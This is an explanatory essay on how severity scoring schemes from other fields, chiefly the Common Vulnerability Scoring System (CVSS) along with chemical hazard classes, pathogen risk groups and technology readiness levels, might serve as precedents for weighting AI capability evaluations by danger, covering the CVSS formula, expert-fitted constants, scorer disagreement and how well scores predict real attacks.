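# Severity scoring systems from other fields as precedents for weighting AI capabilities by danger

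## What does it mean to score a capability by how dangerous it is?

A severity scoring system is a set of rules for turning a judgement about danger into a number or a grade. Security teams grade software flaws this way, chemical suppliers grade their products, and biologists grade pathogens. Engineers use a related scale to grade how mature a new technology is. People use these grades to decide which flaw to repair first or which laboratory may work with a virus.

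Evaluators typically run an AI system on a large set of tasks and report the share it completes. This counts every task equally, so a system that formats spreadsheets well may get the same score as one that could help someone plan a mass poisoning. To measure how dangerous a system's capabilities are with a single score, evaluators have to give some tasks more weight than others and decide how much more.

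### The weighted sum

The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the system's success rate on task i, between 0 and 1, wᵢ is the weight of that task, and Σ means adding up over all the tasks. S is a danger-weighted score. An evaluator can measure every pᵢ by running the task, but somebody has to choose the weights, which are the only part of the score that reflects a judgement of danger.

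Suppose a test has 95 harmless office tasks and 5 tasks that would help someone cause mass harm. System A completes 90% of the harmless tasks and none of the dangerous ones. System B completes 80% of each. The plain average puts A ahead, at 85.5% against 80%. If each harmless task has a weight of 1 and each dangerous task a weight of 20, A scores 85.5 and B scores 156. B moves ahead once the dangerous weight passes about 2.4, and the size of its lead then depends entirely on the weight the evaluator chooses. A weight of 20 means that one point of success on a dangerous task matters as much as twenty points on a harmless one.

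Even with a large weight on dangerous tasks, the sum can rank systems misleadingly. A System C that completes every harmless task and 70% of the dangerous ones would score 165 and rank above B, although it is worse at the dangerous tasks. One remedy is to give harmless tasks a weight of zero, but that ignores general competence, which may well help a person carry out a dangerous plan.

Adding scores together lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so some benchmark designers keep certain scores separate. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether a model's advice fits the circumstances of the person who needs it, combines comprehension, capability, tone and honesty into one weighted score but reports harm separately. The paper explains that averaging would let a fluent answer make up for advice that is unsafe to follow. The results support this choice. Among the more capable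 of the 15 models, capability scores differed by more than a full point, while average harm scores all lay between 2.6 and 3.1.

Weighting test results is ordinary practice. *SQBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 220 production-style tasks, reports both an equal-weight pass rate and a weighted one, in which a middle layer of composite tasks counts for 60% and the layers on either side count for 20% each. Those weights reflect a judgment about what matters in a workflow, whereas danger weights reflect a judgment about how much worse one harm is than another, which is harder to defend and check. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) leaves part of the choice to the reader, with a dashboard setting that controls how much a model's general capability lowers its safety score. Under its formula, a model with 80 out of 100 for safety and 60 for capability would get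 80 at one end of the setting, 40 at the other, and about 57 in the middle, with no change in its test results.

Other researchers decline to calculate a total. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial language models on chemical and biological misuse. They reported separately what a model knows, how well it resists persistent persuasion, and how often it gives in together with how usable the harmful content is when it does. These quantities have different units, and adding them, they write, "would be meaningless". A total would also have hidden the finding that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. In the formula above, every pᵢ is a success rate, so the units match, but the weights still have to put the severity of a cyberattack and a poisoning on the same scale.

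### Hazard, risk, severity and uplift

Scoring a capability by danger requires separating four terms that people blur in everyday speech. Consider a chainsaw in a garden shed. Its **hazard** is its capacity to cause harm, such as cutting through a leg, and it has that capacity even when nobody is using it. **Severity** is how bad the harm would be if it occurred; a severed leg is worse than a scratched boot. **Risk** combines the chance of harm with its severity, given who uses the saw, how often, and in what protective clothing. It is close to zero for a saw behind a locked door. **Uplift** is how much more a person can do with the saw than with the other tools available to them. It is large for someone who owns only a handsaw and roughly zero for a forester with a harvesting machine.

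Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk in the same way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies their methods to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues define risk in nearly the same words in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they define a hazard as an event or activity rather than a thing.

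Two releases from one AI developer show why the difference between hazard and risk matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained model under two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to the public and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks, for vetted users only. Both releases have the same underlying hazard but different risks, and it isn't obvious which is riskier, since Fable has stricter blocks and Mythos has far fewer users. A capability score from the model with its safeguards relaxed mostly reflects hazard. A score from the public version also reflects the safeguards, but still leaves out who is using the model and for what.

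Severity is hard to put on a scale, though it looks like the simplest of the four ideas. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each level had to cover several kinds of harm, including physical injury, economic loss and the disruption of institutions, so two experts who both answer 4 may have quite different disasters in mind.

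Uplift is the idea that most clearly separates a dangerous capability from an impressive one. Carter Musheno makes this distinction in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. He compares the harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI may add rungs. Musheno says explicitly that the gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be.

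Test designers often weight questions by difficulty, as Jin and colleagues do in their measure of hazardous knowledge. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model knows, but it would be a poor way to estimate danger, because a very hard task may be harmless and an easy one may supply the only step an attacker is missing. The size of the uplift also depends on the actor, so giving each task a single weight assumes a particular user. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment helps little without centrifuges, but it may help a state that has them a good deal.

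Evaluators use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can measure capability. Other industries score risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They regard such limits as the more principled approach for AI too, but judge estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help decide where to set them.

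### What kind of number a score is

The aviation limit is on a **ratio scale**, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios. For example, ten failures per billion flight-hours is ten times as many as one. An **ordinal scale**, such as places in a race, gives only the order of items, not the distances between them. The runner in second place may have finished a stride or a minute behind the winner.

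Most danger grades are ordinal, but the weights in the formula also have to express ratios, so a weight of 20 must mean twenty times as much as a weight of 1. If an evaluator multiplies by a severity level from 1 to 5, a task at level 4 counts twice as much as a task at level 2, whether or not anyone believes the harm is twice as bad. A more modest option is to treat the result only as a ranking. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which rates the security risk of add-on skills for AI agents, multiplies its ratings by weights of 2 and 1.5, chosen by judgement, and treats the results mainly as a ranking.

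**Rater agreement** is how often different people, or the same person at different times, give the same item the same score. Broad questions tend to lower it. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates in the relevant field scored each of 173 AI responses to hazardous scientific queries. Their agreement on overall harm was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was higher on two narrower questions, at 0.81 for whether someone could carry out the instructions and 0.77 for how much the response added to what the public can already find. A combined score computed from those parts reached 0.83, though some of that last gain may be automatic because the formula multiplies every rater's scores by the same preset severity level.

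Raters can also agree about order while disagreeing about level. Jin and colleagues compared three human experts with a language model used as a judge. The judge ranked items in broadly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance to misuse and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher, respectively, on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. This disagreement is a problem for anyone setting weights, because accurate weights depend on getting the level right.

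Agreement between two language models is even weaker evidence. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety reasoning in robots and other embodied agents, used two language models to rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94. But two models trained on much of the same text could easily make the same mistakes. *CAPSafe* also compared the ordering with human judgments, which matched it in 93% of cases, but this check covered only 30 pairs of hazards. The two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which presumably made them easier to rank.

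**Predictive validity** is how well a score forecasts the outcome its users care about. Scorers can agree on a score even if it forecasts nothing. In one study that Musheno describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants attempted multistage work in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed it. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that AI was no help. Still, a danger score based on the written protocols would have indicated a large effect that the laboratory trial did not detect.

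### Four schemes that already exist

People in other fields have long been choosing severity levels and dealing with the results. The table describes four families of scoring schemes.

| Scheme | What is scored | Who scores it | Form of the result | Decision it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A flaw in software | Vendors and researchers, with adjustments by the organisation that runs the software | A number from 0 to 10, with a code showing how the scorer reached it | How urgently to deal with the flaw |
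| Globally Harmonized System (GHS) | A chemical substance or mixture | Usually the manufacturer or importer, in some places a regulator | A category for each type of hazard, usually with 1 as the most severe | Labels, safety data sheets, and rules for handling and transport |
| Biosafety risk groups | A pathogen | National authorities and expert committees | One of four groups, with 4 as the most dangerous | Laboratory precautions |
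| Technology readiness levels (TRL) | A technology under development | The project team or outside reviewers | A level from 1 to 9, with 9 as the most proven | Whether to move to the next stage, or to rely on the technology in use |

Some severity scales run in opposite directions. Category 1 chemicals are the most hazardous on their scale, while Risk Group 1 pathogens are the least dangerous on theirs. The numbers show only rank order, so treating them as quantities leads to mistakes.

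The schemes also measure different things. FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS, states under one heading that "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". Its *User Guide* (2019) describes the base score as built from qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users. Getting closer to risk requires information about current threats and the particular network, which only the organisation using the software can supply, according to the security company Rapid7 (2023). In practice, most users had worked from the base score alone. Yet SC Magazine reports that nearly all security teams use CVSS scores to set priorities, a decision that depends on risk.

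The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* classifies chemicals by their intrinsic hazards, regardless of how much of a chemical anyone will breathe in. It sorts them by type of hazard so that people who handle, transport and use them can get information about the dangers. Within most types, Category 1 covers the most severe effects and later categories cover lesser ones, according to the UN training institute UNITAR.

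Biologists assign pathogens to risk groups by how badly they harm an individual, how readily they spread through the community, and whether an effective treatment or vaccine exists. A new vaccine could therefore in principle move a virus to a lower group without any change in the virus. Technology readiness levels, which began at NASA, measure a technology's maturity, not its danger, so a smoke alarm and a nerve-gas shell can both be at level 9. The scale is still relevant to AI because a capability that works once in a demonstration differs from one that works reliably in the field, and a danger score has to account for that difference somehow.

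The usefulness of any of these schemes for a danger-weighted AI score depends on four tests. First, scorers have to agree. If one panel gives a task a weight of 5 and another gives it 50, S depends on which panel the evaluator chose. Second, the score has to predict the harm its users want to avoid or, in the case of technology readiness, the delay and expense. Third, the arithmetic has to make sense, so that sums and multiples of the grades correspond to something real. Fourth, the score has to stay reliable when it is used for decisions, since people with something to lose will learn how to get a better grade. Koessler and colleagues raise this last worry about AI, warning that a firm limit on acceptable risk gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

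## How does the Common Vulnerability Scoring System produce a number?

To produce a CVSS score, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a software flaw, and a published formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring et al., 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, traces the scheme to 2003, when an advisory council to the US government asked security experts to design a common way of rating flaws. FIRST took it over in 2005 and has revised it several times. Version 3.1 came out in 2019, and version 4.0, which calculates the score differently, followed in 2023.

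### Eight questions about a flaw

The official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, calls the eight questions base metrics. Four concern how easily someone could attack the flaw, and three concern the damage. The remaining one, scope, is whether the damage crosses a security boundary, as when an attacker breaks out of a program's sandbox and reaches the rest of the computer. Each answer to the other seven questions has a fixed constant.

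| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Possible values and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
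| User interaction | Whether someone else has to do something, such as install a program | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed, which determines the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
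| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target system well, and to score the reasonable worst case. The score doesn't directly include the chance that anyone will attack, although the attack metrics reflect something like likelihood. For example, FIRST gives network flaws the largest constant because more people can reach a machine over the internet than can get physical access to it.

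Analysts write the eight answers as a string of abbreviations called a vector. For instance, a vector containing AV:N and PR:N describes a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network without prior access. FIRST's terms of use require anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it. The specification also sorts scores into named bands: None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

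### Working out a 9.8

When scope is unchanged, the formula has four steps. The letters C, I and A stand for the constants for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

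If the impact is zero, the score is zero however easy the attack would be.

One example is a flaw that anyone on the internet can attack at will, with no account and no help from a user, and that gives the attacker full control of the data and the system. All three damage metrics are high, so the impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.915. Multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8.

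Every constant in that calculation is the largest available, so 9.8 is the highest score possible with unchanged scope. Mell and colleagues counted 73,446 entries with version 3.1 scores in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, in January 2021. This vector was the most common, with 9,979 entries, or about 14%.

Each additional loss adds less to the score than the one before, so the formula is not a weighted sum of the eight answers. With the attack metrics unchanged, a flaw that causes one total loss scores 7.5, one that causes two scores 9.1, and one that causes three scores 9.8. The formula multiplies the attack metrics together, so a single obstacle lowers the whole exploitability figure. If the attacker has to touch the machine physically, the 9.8 flaw drops to 6.8, which puts it in the Medium band, below a remote flaw that can only crash the system.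 Whether that order is right depends on who might get near the machine.

CVSS uses different constants and equations when the scope is changed. The constants for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, the formula multiplies the total by 1.08, and the impact equation gains a term raised to the 15th power. The specification does not explain the exponent.

### Two different flaws with the same score

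Suppose one flaw only lets an outsider read every patient record at a clinic, and another only lets an outsider take the clinic's server offline. If both are equally easy to attack over the network, each has one high damage metric and two at zero. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, the exploitability is 3.89 as before, and both flaws score 7.5. A flaw that lets an outsider alter the records without reading them also scores 7.5.

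Both cases are common. In the January 2021 data, 3,228 entries had the vector for the pure leak and 3,834 had the one for the pure crash. Their vectors differ, but they have the same score, so sorting a list by score alone does not separate them. Some vectors have to share a score, because the eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations and the scale has only 101 possible scores, an average of about 26 combinations per score.

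FIRST offers a way to separate them. Optional "environmental" metrics let the organisation that runs the software rate how much it needs each property. A high rating multiplies the corresponding constant by 1.5, and a low one multiplies it by 0.5. If the clinic rates confidentiality as a high need and availability as a low one, the leak rises from 7.5 to 9.3 and the crash falls from 7.5 to 5.7. These multipliers are true weights, and the person who chooses them knows what the machine is for. But somebody has to choose them for each system, and Rapid7 points out that the optional metrics take time and resources that organisations might prefer to spend elsewhere.

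A further optional group, the "temporal" metrics, covers changing facts such as whether working attack code exists and whether the vendor has released a fix. In version 3.1 these can only lower a score, and not by much. With the most reassuring answers (no known attack code, an official fix and real doubt about whether the flaw exists), the 9.8 flaw drops to 7.8, which is still High.

### Where the constants came from

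The constants in the CVSS equation come from fitting it to expert judgements, not from measurement. Between 2014 and 2015 the CVSS Special Interest Group, the FIRST committee that maintains the scheme, collected a set of real flaws and wrote out the vector for each. Members then used their own judgement to assign each vector a severity level, which had a target range of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High. This produced a lookup table for a small number of the possible vectors. The group then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each labelled vector in its target range and produce sensible scores for the rest. FIRST says the mathematicians were from Deloitte & Touche.

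The committee therefore decided the severities first and then fitted the arithmetic to them. The constant of 0.62 for an adjacent network is a value that, together with all the others, gave the example flaws roughly the scores the committee wanted. It isn't an estimate of how many attackers can reach such a network.

Even then, the mathematicians could not find an equation that kept every labelled vector inside its range. FIRST explains that correcting one misplaced vector tended to push others further out. The committee settled for an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, so a flaw its members considered High might score in the upper part of Medium or the lower part of Critical. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the committee never published the labelled flaws.

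The maintainers have also adjusted the formula for reasons that have little to do with severity. FIRST's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* describes an earlier revision, made when flaws were bunching at a few scores and high scores were scarce. The committee worked on the formulas with help from NIST statisticians to get a better spread. A better spread makes a list easier to sort, but it also means the distance between two scores partly reflects the committee's wish to use the whole scale.

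### The objection and the reply

In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, the best-known criticism of the formula, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) object that the specification never justifies its arithmetic. One of them, Art Manion, had already criticised CVSS publicly while serving on the committee that maintains it, as he acknowledges in his slides for *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017).

The critics point out that the answers to the eight questions are only ordinal, yet the formula replaces them with numbers and then multiplies and adds those numbers as if they were measured quantities. They compare this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The objection applies to many schemes besides CVSS, but it goes further here because the constants also set how much unrelated things count relative to each other.

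The formula uses the same constant, 0.62, for an adjacent network, for low privileges when scope is unchanged, and for required user interaction. In each case it replaces 0.85 and cuts exploitability by 27%. The formula therefore treats having to be on the same local network, having to hold an ordinary user account and having to trick somebody into clicking as exactly equal obstacles. They might be equal, but the specification contains no evidence that they are.

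NIST's reply appeared the following year, with Spring as its second author. Mell, Spring and colleagues tested whether the equation does its job of reproducing the opinion of the people who maintain it. They did not address whether the equation makes sense. They took the 66 vectors that covered 90% of the entries in the database and recruited 12 members of the CVSS committee, including Spring. A program showed each expert two vectors at a time, and the expert rated the first as much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the second. The program used the answers to sort all 66 by severity, which took the experts 3.5 hours on average. The instructions were to rely on personal judgement and not on existing CVSS scores.

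A voting procedure then merged the 12 orderings into one. Where one expert put a vector above another and a second expert put it below, the procedure counted the two votes as a vote for equality. The merged ordering had 16 levels of severity. The researchers then searched for the scores closest to the actual CVSS scores that were consistent with this ordering. On average the two sets differed by 0.13 points, and the largest difference was 0.40. Of the 66 vectors, 65 fell into the same band under both sets of scores. The exception was a flaw that gives complete control to an attacker who is on the adjacent network and already has administrator privileges. Its CVSS score is 6.8, a Medium, and the experts' ordering put it at 7.2, a High.

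This is a good result for the equation, but the method tends to produce small differences. Suppose the experts rank flaw X above flaw Y, and CVSS gives X 7.5 and Y 4.0. The distance is zero because the order already matches, even if the experts think X is only slightly worse. (A verdict of "much more severe" does require a minimum gap.) The study therefore mostly tests whether CVSS puts flaws in the right order, and it provides little evidence that the gaps between scores are the right size. Mell and colleagues agree that arithmetic of this kind is "invalid in most cases" and defend it on the condition that people use the scores only to rank flaws. By their account, a 9.8 is worse than a 4.9 but not twice as bad, so the scores would not work as weights in a danger-weighted sum.

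The experts also disagreed much more than the merged ordering shows. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of vectors, and they ranked 14.4% of pairs in opposite orders. One expert, whose answers stood out from the others', offered to repeat the exercise and gave a different answer for 27.9% of pairs the second time. Another had done all the ratings backwards, which the researchers noticed and corrected. Averaging over 12 people smooths out most of these differences, but a company that asks one analyst to rank its security flaws doesn't get that benefit.

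The study covered only 66 vectors, fewer than 3% of those with a score above zero. Mell and colleagues say that neither they nor FIRST had formally checked the equation on the other 2,430. This may not matter much for everyday use, because those vectors describe only a tenth of published flaws. It would matter more for an unusual flaw, where an analyst has less experience to rely on.

The larger gap is that comparing the CVSS equation with expert opinion can't show whether its scores reflect harm. NIST (2022) explains that the maintainers relied on expert opinion because no "ground truth" had been available on which to base CVSS measurements. Learning whether the high-scoring flaws are the ones attackers use requires records of real attacks, and learning whether analysts describe the same flaw in the same way requires separate experiments. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*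 (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 drops the old equation and the constants for each metric value. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists eleven base metrics, up from eight. The Scope metric is gone, and analysts now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attacker can go on to damage. User interaction now has three values instead of two, which distinguishes a victim who must take a deliberate step from one who only has to use the system normally.

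To turn the answers into a number, the maintainers first sorted the vectors into classes. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Spring worked, describes six "equivalence sets", each of which reduces one or more metrics to a few levels. Vectors with the same six levels belong to the same class, which FIRST calls a MacroVector. Experts then compared vectors from different classes, and the maintainers used the comparisons to rank the classes from least to most severe. A lookup table gives each class its score.

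A last step, interpolation, distinguishes between flaws within a class. Suppose, to simplify, that one class scores 8.0 and the next one down scores 7.6. The worst flaw in the upper class gets 8.0, and a flaw halfway towards the lower class gets 7.8. The real calculation averages several such gaps. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers meant to keep these adjustments within the uncertainty of the experts' ranking, so that a small difference in score wouldn't suggest more knowledge than the experts had.

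This answers part of the objection. The ranking comes directly from comparing whole flaws, so nobody has to decide how much an adjacent network should count relative to a user's click. But the scores are still positions in an order, and interpolating between them treats the gaps as if they had a size. The ranking also depends on expert opinion about severity. Because the scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, many different vectors must still share the same score.

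Version 4.0 also changed the names of scores to show which metrics they use. A score from the base metrics alone is a CVSS-B. Adding threat information, which replaces the temporal metrics, makes it a CVSS-BT, adding environmental information makes it a CVSS-BE, and using all three groups makes it a CVSS-BTE. Readers can therefore see whether anyone has adjusted a score for current attacks or for a particular network. If nobody has, the calculation assumes the highest severity for the missing metrics, so a CVSS-B is a worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding the other two groups and explains how an organisation can do so in stages. CERT/CC's own implementation of version 4.0 assigns a flaw to one of the named bands and gives no numerical score.

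## Do high vulnerability scores predict attacks, and do scorers agree?

Two analysts who know the same facts about a software flaw can still get different CVSS scores, because the formula calculates the score from their answers to eight questions, and they may answer differently. NIST's test of the equation didn't cover this step, since its experts compared vectors (sets of answers) that somebody else had already filled in. Wunder and colleagues tested it in the winter of 2020–21 by asking 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four flaws each with version 3.1, based on short written descriptions. The participants had an average of 6.5 years' experience with CVSS, and half rated themselves as advanced or expert users.

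### How far scorers agree

Experienced users had told the researchers which questions cause arguments, so the study concentrated on three of them: attack vector, user interaction and scope. The researchers took the correct answers from FIRST's worked examples of the same or similar flaws, and the table shows how many participants gave them. Two of the flaws involve cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

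| Question | Flaw | Correct answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Attack vector | Banking app that lets an attacker pose as the bank's server | Network | About 60% |
| User interaction | Cross-site scripting through a link the victim has to click | Required | 76% |
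| User interaction | Cross-site scripting stored on a page the victim visits | Required | 58% |
| Scope | Both cross-site scripting flaws | Changed | About 40% |
| Scope | The Chrome flaw, the Acrobat flaw and a database flaw | Unchanged | About 60% |

Some of this disagreement arises because a malicious PDF usually arrives over the internet but does its damage on the victim's own computer, so an analyst can make a case for either "network" or "local". FIRST treats a file that one program downloads and another opens as a local attack, but it spreads the guidance across several documents. This one answer accounts for the full point between the Chrome flaw's score of 8.8 and the Acrobat flaw's 7.8, since the official answers to the other seven questions are the same.

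Scope was much worse. About 60% of participants answered "unchanged" for all five flaws, whether or not that was correct, so their answers contained almost no information about each flaw. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Switching only the scope answer from "unchanged" to "changed" raises the database flaw's score from 7.2 (High) to 9.1 (Critical).

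Mistakes can also cancel out. The stored cross-site scripting flaw has an official score of 5.4. An analyst who thinks it needs no user interaction gets 6.4, and one who thinks the scope is unchanged gets 4.6. An analyst who makes both mistakes gets 5.4 again. Two people can therefore give the same score while disagreeing on two of the eight questions, which is a good reason to compare vectors as well as totals.

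Measures of agreement have a similar problem. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement. It was below 0.1 for all five scope questions, 0.33 for Chrome's attack vector and 0.21 for Acrobat's. For the banking app it was 0.75, although participants were about as divided as they were over the PDFs. The coefficient treats the possible answers as evenly spaced, so "network" and "adjacent network" are one step apart, while "network" and "local" are two. Most of the disagreement over the app was between "network" and "adjacent network". Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from treating an ordinal scale as if its points were evenly spaced.

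Participants with more years of CVSS experience did not get measurably more answers right, and neither did those who had attended FIRST's training courses, though few had. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in performance, so Wunder and colleagues attributed the errors mostly to the questions themselves.

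They also cite two earlier studies with similar results. In a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, 384 participants scored flaws with version 2 of CVSS, and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from the official ones. Allodi and colleagues (2020) gave 30 flaws to 73 people, a mix of security professionals, security students and computer science students. The computer science students were the least accurate, but the other groups' scores also varied widely. Accuracy improved with experience. The study left out scope because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about how to rate it.

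### The same scorer, nine months later

Nine months after their main survey, Wunder and colleagues had 59 of the participants rate two vulnerabilities they had rated before, along with two new ones. Of the 59, 68% gave at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities a different severity level.

That figure is a share of people, and it sounds worse than the share of ratings that changed, which was 43% (51 of 118 repeated ratings). If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people who rate two flaws will change at least one, so the two figures reflect the same amount of inconsistency. Of the changed ratings, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, which looks like noise rather than raters gradually becoming stricter.

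The study probably overstates how inconsistent everyday scoring is. The researchers chose questions known to cause disagreement, and for the follow-up they picked the flaws that had produced more of it. They also included two weaknesses that arguably shouldn't get a CVSS score, because they help an attacker but cause no damage by themselves. One is the absence of a browser setting that protects login cookies, and 15 of the 27 people who rated it twice changed its severity level. Analysts at work usually know more about a flaw than a short description contains, and 55% of participants said co-workers always or often review their scores.

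Even so, these were ordinary types of flaw, including the top three on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. A new experiment would have to test whether analysts agree any better on the damage ratings that replaced scope in version 4.0.

### Do attackers use the flaws with high scores?

Even if scorers agreed perfectly, their scores might not predict attacks. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) is the best-known test of whether they do. It uses a case-control study, a method borrowed from medicine. To link smoking to lung cancer, doctors took people who had the disease and similar people who didn't, and compared how many in each group had smoked. In the software version, a real-world attack takes the place of the disease, and a high CVSS score takes the place of smoking.

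The researchers took 49,599 flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. Their cases were the 1,277 flaws for which the security company Symantec had recorded a real attack. A simple comparison already suggested that the score predicted attacks poorly, since 21% of the attacked flaws scored below 6. But attacked flaws might differ from the rest in ways that distort the comparison, so the researchers drew random samples from the database with the same mix of damage ratings as the attacked flaws. They repeated the draw 400 times and reported the median result.

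In these samples, attackers had used 5% of the flaws that scored 6 or more and 1.4% of the flaws that scored less, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points. Allodi and Massacci compare this with the 43% risk reduction they cite for seat belts, and conclude that patching by score alone gives very little protection. In their 2014 journal version, which has revised figures, they go further and say that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score is equivalent to picking flaws at random.

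CVSS did somewhat better in the 2013 data than the seat-belt comparison suggests. A flaw with a score of 6 or more was about 3.6 times as likely to be attacked as one with a lower score, so the score had some predictive value. But many flaws get high scores and few are attacked. A team that fixed every flaw scoring 6 or more would have fixed 92% of the attacked flaws in the samples, along with 76% of the flaws that nobody had attacked.

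Matching the samples on damage may also have understated how well the score predicts attacks. Damage ratings make up a large part of CVSS, so comparing flaws with similar damage ratings removes some of the differences the score was supposed to measure. Allodi and Massacci chose to report these samples because they gave the most statistically significant results.

Other evidence predicted attacks much better than the score alone. Among flaws with published demonstration attack code, 11.8% of those scoring 6 or more were attacked, compared with 1.3% of those scoring lower. Among flaws in the ready-made attack kits that criminals sell to each other, the figures were 82% and 20%. The kits contained only 114 flaws, and just ten of the low-scoring ones entered the comparison, but the kits are informative because someone had already decided those flaws were worth attacking and built the attacks.

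The data also suggest that attackers are willing to do extra work when the reward is large. Flaws that were moderately difficult to attack and caused a lot of damage made up 32.5% of the attacked flaws but only 7.7% of the database. CVSS lowers a flaw's score when an attack is harder, which makes sense if attackers pick targets at random but less sense if they weigh effort against reward.

Symantec's records mostly cover widespread attacks on popular software. Allodi and Massacci acknowledge that a targeted attack on one company is less likely to appear in them, so their results don't extend to organisations with a determined enemy. They also used version 2 of CVSS, in which the exploitability part of the score was nearly the same for every flaw.

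A newer study suggests that the basic pattern has lasted. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on the same 600 flaws, all of which Microsoft had disclosed in its monthly security updates between April and July 2024. Attackers were known to have used 13 of them. CVSS gave 12 of those 13 a score of at least 7, but it scored more than half of all 600 flaws that high. No more than about 4% of the flaws that scored at least 7 were therefore known to have been used in attacks. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but 4% is close to the 5% in the older study, which used different data, a different version of CVSS and a different cut-off.

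### How good an answer is "severity, not risk"?

FIRST responds to this kind of criticism by saying that CVSS measures severity, not risk. This is somewhat persuasive. A flaw that would let an attacker take over a hospital's network is severe even if nobody ever exploits it, so counting attacks can't show that the rating was wrong.

But many people use CVSS as if it measured risk. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants said their workplace uses it to decide which flaws to fix first, and 56% said it goes into their risk assessments. Only 55% use either of the optional scores. A warning in the manual has little effect when a buyer, a regulator or a manager asks for the score. FIRST isn't solely responsible, though. Allodi and Massacci point to a US government protocol that told organisations to use base scores to help prioritise repairs.

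The reply also doesn't address disagreement between scorers. If 60% of analysts give one answer and 40% give another, they disagree about severity, which is what CVSS is supposed to measure.

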